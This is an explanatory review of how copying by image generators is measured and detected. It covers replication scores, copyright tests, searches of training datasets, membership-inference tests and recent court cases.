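Each labeller rated 4,000 pairs and set aside about 600 doubtful ones for a vote. Only one person judged each of the other pairs (about 85 per cent), so we can't tell from the labels how often two people would have agreed.

The researchers' own network, PDF-Embedding, gives each image six vectors, one per level. To rate a pair of images, it computes the cosine similarity between their vectors at each level and predicts the level where the similarity is highest. During training, a pair labelled 3 also counts partly as a 2 and a 4, so the loss is smaller when the prediction is close to the label than when it is far off.

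| Tool | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| PDF-Embedding | 0.56 |
| GPT-4V, a general model that takes images and text | 0.47 |
| DINOv2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 0.37 |
| SSCD | 0.29 |

SSCD's low correlation may be due as much to the labels as to SSCD. Wang and colleagues also confirmed 100 pairs at level 5 for each of seven generators. SSCD's average similarity on these supposedly total replications was between 0.12 and 0.30, far below the 0.5 at which Somepalli and colleagues began inspecting images in their 2022 study. In one example, the original shows only the face of the film character Groot, and the generated image shows his whole body. Labellers who accept that as replication are judging whether the subject is the same, whereas SSCD is designed to detect edited copies, which helps explain the low scores.

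The choice has a large effect on measured copying rates. PDF-Embedding searched a gallery of 12 million LAION images and placed between 10.9 per cent (SDXL) and 20.2 per cent (Midjourney) of each generator's outputs at level 4 or 5. The 2022 study found 1.88 per cent with SSCD and a gallery of the same size. The generators and prompts also differed, but PDF-Embedding's looser definition of copying probably accounts for much of the gap. False matches must also add to it, as in any search of that size.

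### A detector that combines three kinds of feature

Chen and colleagues, whose 2026 paper treats copying as a spectrum, tried to separate copies from stylistic imitations with two thresholds. Their detector extracts features of small patches, CLIP features and texture features from each image, and a small network merges them into one embedding. A pair counts as a copy if the cosine similarity of the merged embeddings exceeds 0.938. The detector then compares each kind of feature separately and takes a weighted average of the three scores. It labels the pair an exact copy if the average exceeds 0.970, and a style copy otherwise.

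The test set of about 25 exact copies, 200 style copies and 1,000 unrelated pairs is too small to support strong claims. Even if the detector caught all 25 exact copies, it could still miss up to 11 per cent of exact copies in general. If it flagged none of the 1,000 unrelated pairs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 36,000 false matches per query against 12 million images.

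The tuning further weakens the result. The paper mentions a held-out set for choosing the 0.938 threshold, but according to its description of the experiments, the researchers chose both that value and the feature weights on the same in-house pairs. The unrelated pairs are also easier than those in a real search, because the researchers drew them at random from the same class of image, whereas a search returns the most similar picture in the corpus.

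The paper's own figures contradict its claim that the detector withstands edits. One generated image scored 0.974 against its source, but seven of ten altered versions of it scored below the 0.938 threshold, so the detector would have missed them. A mirrored version scored 0.886, and one with a tenth of the picture covered scored 0.748. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because in another example the four candidates ranked just below the best match were different pictures, yet they scored between 0.850 and 0.878.

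The detector's most useful feature is that it separates exact copies from style copies, but this distinction is based on 25 examples of one class. If editing slightly lowers an exact copy's similarity, the score could fall below 0.970 and the detector would label it a style copy.

### Recognizing a famous picture and reusing it

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, argue that a single replication score does not separate whether an image calls a known work to mind from how much of that work it reuses. If someone asks a generator for "The Dark Side of the Moon", the result usually has a prism and a rainbow, like the 1973 Pink Floyd album cover. A viewer recognizes the cover even if the generator has drawn a new picture.

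The study used 767 titles from Wikidata, a public database. It included only titles with Wikipedia articles in more than 20 languages and excluded those that contain names, such as *Mona Lisa*. Of these, 374 belong to still images such as paintings and album covers, and 393 to films and series. Five generators made ten images from each title.

An image counts as recognized if its CLIP similarity to the famous work is above 0.7. To measure reuse, the researchers cut each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and used DINOv3 to compare every generated square with every square of the original. A square counts as reused if its best match anywhere in the original scores above 0.6. This measures similar content rather than identical pixels, so a carefully redrawn detail may also count.

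They combine the two measures for each title and generator:

$$\text{transformation}=\text{share recognized}\times(1-\text{share reused})$$

If viewers would recognize eight images out of ten, and those eight reuse a quarter of their squares on average, the score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. You can't tell from the score alone which factor is low. A generator that evokes a painting half the time and reuses nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that evokes it every time and reuses half the picture.

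| Generator | Still images: recognized | Still images: reused | Films and series: recognized | Films and series: reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 62% | 28% | 82% | 21% |
| SDXL | 57% | 25% | 68% | 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 54% | 17% | 88% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 49% | 26% | 87% | 29% |
| Flux Schnell | 40% | 11% | 68% | 25% |

Recognition and reuse tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.58 for still images and 0.40 for films and series, but exceptions are common enough to matter. Stable Diffusion 3 evoked more of the still images than Stable Diffusion 2 but reused less of them.

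To compare their measure with others, the researchers pasted known amounts of one picture into another.

| Share of picture copied | Reuse measure | SSCD | PDF-Embedding (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.97 | 0.95 | 4.7 |
| Half | 0.51 | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| A quarter | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

The test favours the reuse measure, because the researchers copied whole squares and the measure counts squares. On average, SSCD scores also track the amount copied, but the scores for half-copied pictures ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss some of them. The paper reports a spread of 0.15 for these scores, which is too large for that range, so one of the figures must be wrong.

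The researchers also sorted the generators' outputs by PDF-Embedding's score. At the top level, 5, the reused share of a still image ranged from 4 to 93 per cent. For example, Stable Diffusion 3's version of *Napoleon Crossing the Alps* received a high replication score because it keeps the painting's arrangement, although the generator redrew the details from a different perspective.

Two details soften this result. Level 5 had only 24 still-image cases, and each seems to be the average for one title and one generator rather than a single pair of images, since the cases at all levels total almost exactly 374 titles times five generators. The levels are also PDF-Embedding's predictions, which correlate only moderately with human labels, so some of the range may come from its errors rather than a fault in the scale. The scale is still informative on average, with mean reuse rising from 4 per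 cent at level 0 to 49 per cent at level 5.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic checked both measures against ratings from 300 people, with three people rating each of 1,000 pairs of still images. The recognition test matched the majority judgment 91 per cent of the time, though answering "recognized" for every pair would have been right about 79 per cent of the time. The reuse measure had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.84 among pairs with high reuse and 0.68 among those with low reuse, but only 0.35 among those in between, where a reliable score would be most useful.

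Changing the words of a prompt showed how much recognition depends on the title. Replacing one word with a synonym, such as "The Shriek" for *The Scream*, made all five generators evoke the work less often. A literal description of the picture usually reduced recognition less than a synonym did. The images that remained recognizable reused less of the original. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, distinctive titles worked best, while *The Kiss*, a common phrase, almost never evoked the famous image. If that title refers to Klimt's painting, the model still reproduced the painting whenever a prompt asked for Klimt's style.

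### Why copyright separates style from expression

The distinction matters legally because copyright protects original expression, not ideas. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), which tries to define copyright protection for generative models, gives the example of a cookbook, whose text and pictures can be protected but whose cooking methods cannot. To prove copying, the owner of a work must show that the new work is substantially similar and that its maker had a reasonable opportunity to see the original. The tests for substantial similarity are vague and vary by jurisdiction.

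Copyright generally does not protect an artist's style apart from any particular picture, though the boundary is not perfectly clear. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) says only that style "is not always protected", and notes that a model often learns an artist's style from images that nobody authorized it to use.

No distance matches this legal distinction. CSD may score the new mountain scene close to the harbour painting, though the two share nothing that copyright usually protects. A generated room with one copied sofa may score close to zero on SSCD, though the sofa could matter in a legal dispute. Two photographers standing in the same spot can take nearly identical pictures without either having seen the other's.

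Courts often ask how an ordinary observer would compare the works. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this standard is failing because people tell AI-generated art from human art only about 58 per cent of the time. But recognising AI-generated art is a different task from judging whether two pictures resemble each other. They propose a statistical test of whether a generator's outputs, taken together, differ from a body of existing work. The test often needs only 5 to 10 images from each group, but it cannot show that a particular picture is not a copy, since a model that copies one image in 10,000 would still pass as distinct.

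### A scale or a firm boundary?

The best argument for a graded scale is that most real cases lie between the extremes. More than three-quarters of the pairs that Wang and colleagues collected received a level from 1 to 4, and a yes-or-no label would have put a pair just below the cut-off in the same class as a pair with nothing in common. A graded scale also lets people choose a cut-off based on the consequences they face. A developer cleaning a corpus might act at level 5, while an illustrator worried about a commission might want to look at every pair above level 2.

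The argument for a firm boundary is that no amount of shared style amounts to copying. On a single scale, a picture that matches a painter's palette, brushwork and favourite subjects can get the same grade as a picture with one copied figure, although only the second reproduces part of a particular work. A fixed rule also lets two investigators get the same count from the same images, while a grade of 3 depends on who is grading.

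*AMCR* (2025), a system for assessing copyright risk, draws a boundary by treating any similarity score above a threshold as infringement. This loses the main advantage of a boundary, because the score still mixes style with content and the threshold only sets how much of that mixture counts as infringement.

The evidence favours treating copying and shared style as separate kinds of likeness, each measured by degree. An investigator would report separately how much of a particular picture reappears and how closely the style matches. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's measure of reuse is a workable start on measuring copying, though it is least reliable for partial reuse. The style measurement is much weaker, because CSD often cannot tell a painter from a close contemporary.

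## What can someone without the training data find out?

An illustrator, patient or lawyer who suspects that a model was trained on a particular picture usually has the picture but not the training data. They can search public datasets that developers have used, or test the model and infer from its behaviour what it was trained on.

### Have I Been Trained

The best-known search service is Have I Been Trained, a website that the company Spawning launched in 2022. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* describes how visitors could search LAION-5B by keyword or by uploading a picture. According to Xataka On's *‘Have I Been Trained?’ Is a Site That Helps You Find Out*, visitors could also enter a web domain to see which pictures in public datasets came from that domain and its subdomains.

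A domain search matches addresses, so it finds the pictures on an illustrator's own website without comparing images. It misses copies that other people posted elsewhere. An image search can find those copies, but it also returns pictures that merely look similar.

Soon after the launch, a woman known on Twitter as Lapine found a photograph of her own face in the dataset. A doctor had taken it in 2013 for her medical records, and she had signed a form that allowed its use only in her file. The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine does not know how the picture reached the web. While looking for her photographs, journalists at Ars Technica found thousands of similar patient pictures.

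Lapine could confirm the match because she recognized her face and knew the occasion. The record did not include her name, so nobody could generate her face by typing it. But to have the link deleted, LAION's privacy policy required her to supply her name and face, which is a lot to ask of a patient complaining about a loss of privacy. Deleting a link also does not change a model that has already trained on the picture.

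The site may no longer be usable. A catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, last recorded as updated in September 2025, lists it as under maintenance. Artists could use Spawning's registry to record that they did not want their work in future training sets, but it has an effect only if developers choose to check it. LAION also appears to have withdrawn its own search index. Anyone repeating Lapine's search today would probably have to build an index from LAION's links, many of which are dead.

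### Why a hit or a miss can mislead

An image search returns results even when there is no copy to find, so searching with a photograph of a beach at sunset brings up other people's photographs of sunsets. To confirm a match, the searcher has to look for details that two separate photographs would not share, such as a bird in the same position over the same wave, and can compare perceptual hashes as a second check.

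A confirmed match shows that the picture is in LAION-5B, but developers usually trained on selected parts of it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* puts the corpus of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at under 3 per cent of LAION-5B, or around 40 per cent if the model's first stage of training is included. The Decoder also names DALL-E 2 as trained on LAION-5B, although OpenAI has not released that model's training data. Among large models whose training sources are partly known, Knowing Machines' *Models all the way* names only Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as trained on LAION-5B.

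A failed search is weak evidence too that a picture wasn't used in training, because a search can miss a picture that is in the index, and a developer may have taken the picture from another source. Results can also mislead if a picture has changed since it was collected. LAION computed its embeddings from the files it downloaded, but it stores only links, so a search page has to load whatever is at the address now. Suppose an illustrator replaced a drawing with a new one at the same address after LAION collected the original. An image search for the old drawing would find the right record but display the new drawing, and the illustrator might dismiss the result. A domain search would list the address, and the illustrator might wrongly conclude that LAION had collected the new drawing.

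Searching by identifier instead of by image avoids false matches between similar pictures. Exposing.ai, a search engine for datasets used in face recognition research, checks whether a dataset contains a Flickr user's photographs. According to its *FAQ*, it looks for the username, account number or photo number and reports only exact matches. This works because those datasets record where their pictures came from, but it cannot find a copy that someone else uploaded.

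Similar cautions apply to music. *The Atlantic* has a search tool that covers several datasets of songs. Interspace Music's *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data* reports the tool page's warnings that a developer has not necessarily trained on every song the search finds, and that a song it does not find may be in a dataset the tool does not cover.

### The audit of LAION-5B

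In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory audited LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. The researchers first used hash matching to find pictures that child-protection organizations already knew about. They then used the dataset's own embeddings to find the nearest neighbours of those confirmed matches, which could reveal pictures that hash matching would miss because they were on no list.

Stanford worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to identify child sexual abuse material and report the links to the police, according to Fortune (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that Stanford's audit found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organizations validated 1,008. The validated instances are about one in 5.8 million records. A random sample of a million records would probably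 have contained none, so finding them required a targeted search. The unvalidated instances may still be genuine, since nobody can check a picture whose link has died.

LAION took its datasets down just before the report was published and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The new version has about 320 million fewer pairs, so not finding a picture in it is weak evidence that the picture was missing from the original.

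Models trained on the old dataset remained available longer. Stanford had described an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that it was easy to download until the week the cleaned dataset was released, when Runway removed it from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Runway called this a planned retirement of old code.

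### Tracking new datasets

People still scrape artists' work into new datasets. The Taiwanese news report *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找* (林, 2026) describes three scrapes of Cara, a portfolio site whose terms forbid scraping, over nine days in August 2026.

| Date | What the scraper collected |
|---|---|
| 13 August | About 12 million images |
| 15 August | About 9 million image addresses |
| 22 August | About 123,000 images, with names, locations, comments and posts |

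An artist can hash the image files in the first dataset directly. The second lists web addresses, so the artist would have to download the pictures before any of them changed or disappeared. This difference also affects removal. Hugging Face said the second dataset held only addresses, not copies, and the links stayed up.

The first scraper apologized, deleted the dataset and is now helping Cara's founder, the photographer Jingna Zhang, build a tracker called Lantern. An artist would create a one-way fingerprint of each picture, and Lantern would compare the fingerprints with newly published image datasets and alert the artist to any match. It would not store the original pictures. As of September 2026, its developers had not published its detection rate, launch date or a list of the datasets it would cover.

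The matching threshold will strongly affect how many false alerts artists get and how many copies Lantern misses. Suppose the fingerprint were a 64-bit pHash and Lantern counted two images as a match when up to 10 bits differed. Under the coin-toss model, an artist with 500 pictures would get about 60 false alerts from a dataset of 12 million images. A threshold of 5 bits would give almost no false alerts but would miss most slightly cropped copies.

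Croquis, a project by the journalist Sally Herships and the cartoonist Mark Fiore, would search training datasets for an artist's name and work, and prompt models to find out what they have memorized. *The machines are eating my sketchbook*, a New York Cartoons article by a cartoonist who helped publicize the project, presents Croquis's results as proof that can support a demand for payment. The article gives no error rates, and when it was published, artists could only join a waiting list.

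### What developers have to disclose

All of these searches depend on knowing which datasets a developer used. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, which can include image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, the summary should name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, usually the top 10 per cent, but it need not list individual works.

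An illustrator would know where to search if a summary named LAION-5B. If it named a large portfolio platform, the developer could plausibly have collected the illustrator's page there. A small personal website will seldom supply enough content to be listed, and even when a domain is listed, the summary does not show which of its pictures the developer kept after filtering.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training datasets, including whether the datasets contain copyrighted material. This gives an artist even less to search for. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would instead shift the burden of proof. If some indication, such as a model's output, made it plausible that a developer had used a protected work, the court would presume that it had unless the developer showed otherwise. A close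 match between an output and a picture could then matter even if nobody outside the company could search the corpus.

When a training set isn't public, some researchers search a substitute. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative AI Through Search-Based Data Influence Analysis* (2025), Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues first tested their method on a small generator that they trained on 44,000 pictures of fashion items. They used the words of a prompt to shortlist about 90 training images, then picked the 10% that looked most like the output. When they retrained the model without these images, its outputs became less like the reference pictures.

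For large commercial generators, the researchers used publicly available images in place of the unknown training data. Finding a similar public picture shows only that the developer could have collected something like it. The search also starts from the prompt, so it assumes that the relevant images have similar captions, a weakness the researchers leave for future work. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion sometimes copied a picture whose caption had nothing to do with the prompt, and this kind of search would miss those copies.

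### Testing the model with the picture itself

*Has an AI model been trained on your images?* (Bohacek and Farid, 2025), also known as *GenAI Confessions*, proposes a test that does not require access to the training data. It uses image-to-image generation, in which the user gives the model a picture and a caption. A strength setting controls how far the output may depart from the picture. At 0 the model returns the picture unchanged, and at 1 it follows only the caption. Bohacek and Farid expect the output to stay closer to the picture if the model was trained on it.

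One test generates ten images at each of six strengths and measures how far each one is from the original with DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two pictures look to people. A simple classifier then gives a verdict based on the smallest distance at each strength.

In the main experiment, researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on one photograph from each of 100 pairs of similar street photographs from the San Francisco area. A classifier that judged whether a photograph had been used in training was right 85 per cent of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 74 per cent of the training photographs. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 90 per cent of 74 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had memorized.

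A claimant rarely knows which caption the developer used, so Bohacek and Farid repeated the street test with new captions for the training photographs. At a strength of 0.8, the gap between the average distances for training photographs and other photographs shrank from 2.1 to 1.6 standard deviations, which is still large.

These results don't show that the test works on an ordinary picture in a corpus of billions. The street photographs were the only material in the last 100 steps of training, and the model could already reproduce the 74 pictures. The false-alarm rates rest on small samples. Even if the test wrongly flagged none of the 74 comparison pictures, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 4 per cent. The test works only on generators with an adjustable strength setting. Midjourney has one, but on a different scale, so the researchers could report only that ten apparently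 memorized pictures stayed closer to the originals as a group.

### Why membership tests do worse on large models

*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) gives two reasons why membership tests can look better than they are. Researchers often test small models that have trained on each picture hundreds of times, whereas large models may train on a picture only once or twice. Researchers also often take the pictures the model didn't train on from a different collection, so a test can succeed by recognizing which collection a picture came from.

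Liang and You compared the CLIP embeddings of training pictures and outside pictures in two common test designs. Without using the generator, they correctly sorted 88 to 95 per cent of the training pictures and 82 to 96 per cent of the outside ones. The published methods did much worse when both groups came from closely matched collections and the models had been trained on each picture once. Liang and You warn that such tests are not reliable evidence of unauthorized use, including in copyright lawsuits.

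Tests have improved since, but mostly for models that someone has trained further on a small collection. LoFIT, a method from Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, relies on how diffusion models learn. During training, the model receives a picture with added noise and its caption, and tries to predict the noise. If the model trained on a picture with a particular caption, other captions should offer less room to improve the prediction. LoFIT measures that room with

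$$v=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,\delta_i}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

Here *r* is the error in the prediction made with the picture's own caption, and *δ* is the change in the prediction when another caption replaces it. Suppose *r* is (3, 1) and *δ* is (−4, 3). Multiplying the matching components and adding the results gives −9, and dividing by the length of *δ*, which is 5, gives a *v* of −1.8. The negative value means that a small step towards the other caption's prediction would reduce the error, which suggests that the model did not train on the pair. LoFIT averages *v* over many noisy versions of the picture and several other captions, and a higher average is evidence that the model trained on the pair.

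For three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained further on small collections, a training image scored higher than an outside image 90 to 95 per cent of the time. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its original training data, the figure was 60 per cent. An illustrator who can run an open model and read its noise predictions therefore has a fairly good test of whether a hobbyist trained it further on their portfolio, but not of whether the same pictures were in the original training data.

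On the original training data, LoFIT correctly flagged 10.1 per cent of the training images when it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. A flag therefore only about doubles the odds that the model trained on an image. If the chance was 10 per cent before the test, a flag raises it to about 18 per cent.

Cha and colleagues also tested Qi and colleagues' caption-rewording method, which needs only the model's outputs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a training image scored higher than an outside image 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 66 per cent that Qi and colleagues had reported. Both teams used the same public benchmark but prepared its images differently, so the higher figure may not hold for a claimant's images.

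### Many pictures at once

An artist with a whole portfolio has a better chance, because weak evidence from separate pictures adds up. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a set of 30 training images scored higher than a set of outside images more than 95 per cent of the time. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and the pictures are independent, the chance for sets of *L* pictures is

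$$A_L=\Phi\big(\sqrt{L}\;\Phi^{-1}(A_1)\big)$$

where *A*<sub>1</sub> is the chance for single pictures and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Single pictures | Sets of 10 | Sets of 30 | Sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 71% | 84% | 96% |
| 60% | 79% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 66% | 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |

With the lower estimate for the rewording method, used in the top row, sets of 30 are far from conclusive. The formula also assumes that the developer trained on either the whole set or none of it. If the corpus held only half of an artist's pictures, the signal would be half as strong.

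The artist also needs similar pictures from outside the training data for comparison. Works by the same artist that were never online, or that are newer than the model, would be best. Comparing a watercolourist's portfolio with random photographs would repeat the mistake that Liang and You describe.

Qi and colleagues also tested their method on three closed products, DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, and report that it beat an earlier black-box method on all of them. They took the presumed training images from LAION's English collection and the outside images from Flickr uploads made after 1 January 2025. They matched the two groups' embeddings to make the comparison fairer, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the LAION images were in the training data, so the test cannot give a reliable error rate for these products.

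### Similarity evidence in court

Courts have given little guidance on how close an output must be to a picture to show that a developer copied it. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. During the trial, Getty dropped two central claims, one about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and one about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs.

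Getty won a limited trade mark claim because early versions of the model had put its watermarks on generated pictures. A repeated watermark is a partial copy that identifies the source collection but not any one photograph. An outsider can notice it without a hash, an embedding or access to the training data.

A week later, a court in Munich took a different view of stored copies in a case about song lyrics. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the model contained them. A court could draw the same inference about an image generator that reliably returns a near-duplicate of one photograph, though the ruling concerned text.

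Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California in June 2025, alleging that the company used their films without permission and that its service generates their characters. The court had not ruled by September 2026, as 林 notes. American copyright can protect a character as well as particular pictures of it, so an output may infringe even if it has a low SSCD score against every frame of the films.

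Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, challenge the use of similarity to trace an output to its source. They built generators from many parts, each trained on a different subset of the data. Switching off every part trained on a given image shows what the generator would have produced without that image in its training data. They trained 24 such generators on between 256 and 162,770 images, and found that the more images a generator trained on, the less removing any single image changed its outputs. The same was true when they removed every picture of one person or by one artist.

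They then tested attributing each output to the training picture it most resembled. An attribution was wrong if the output still most resembled that picture after all of the picture's influence had been removed from the generator. These errors became more common as the training sets grew. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concludes in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that courts will need other ways to tell copying from coincidence.

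However, removing one picture at a time misses the effect of duplicates. If a corpus contains 500 copies of a photograph, deleting one will barely change the model's near-copy, even though the copies together produced it. Models copy heavily repeated pictures most, so the finding applies best to outputs that loosely resemble many training pictures, and much less to a near-duplicate of one photograph.

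Whatever a search or test finds, a claimant also has to prove that they own the picture. 林 advises keeping layered files, raw photographs, drafts, publication dates and licence letters. 林 also advises recording a dataset's name, creator, file list and update date as soon as a match appears, because the dataset's page may later change.
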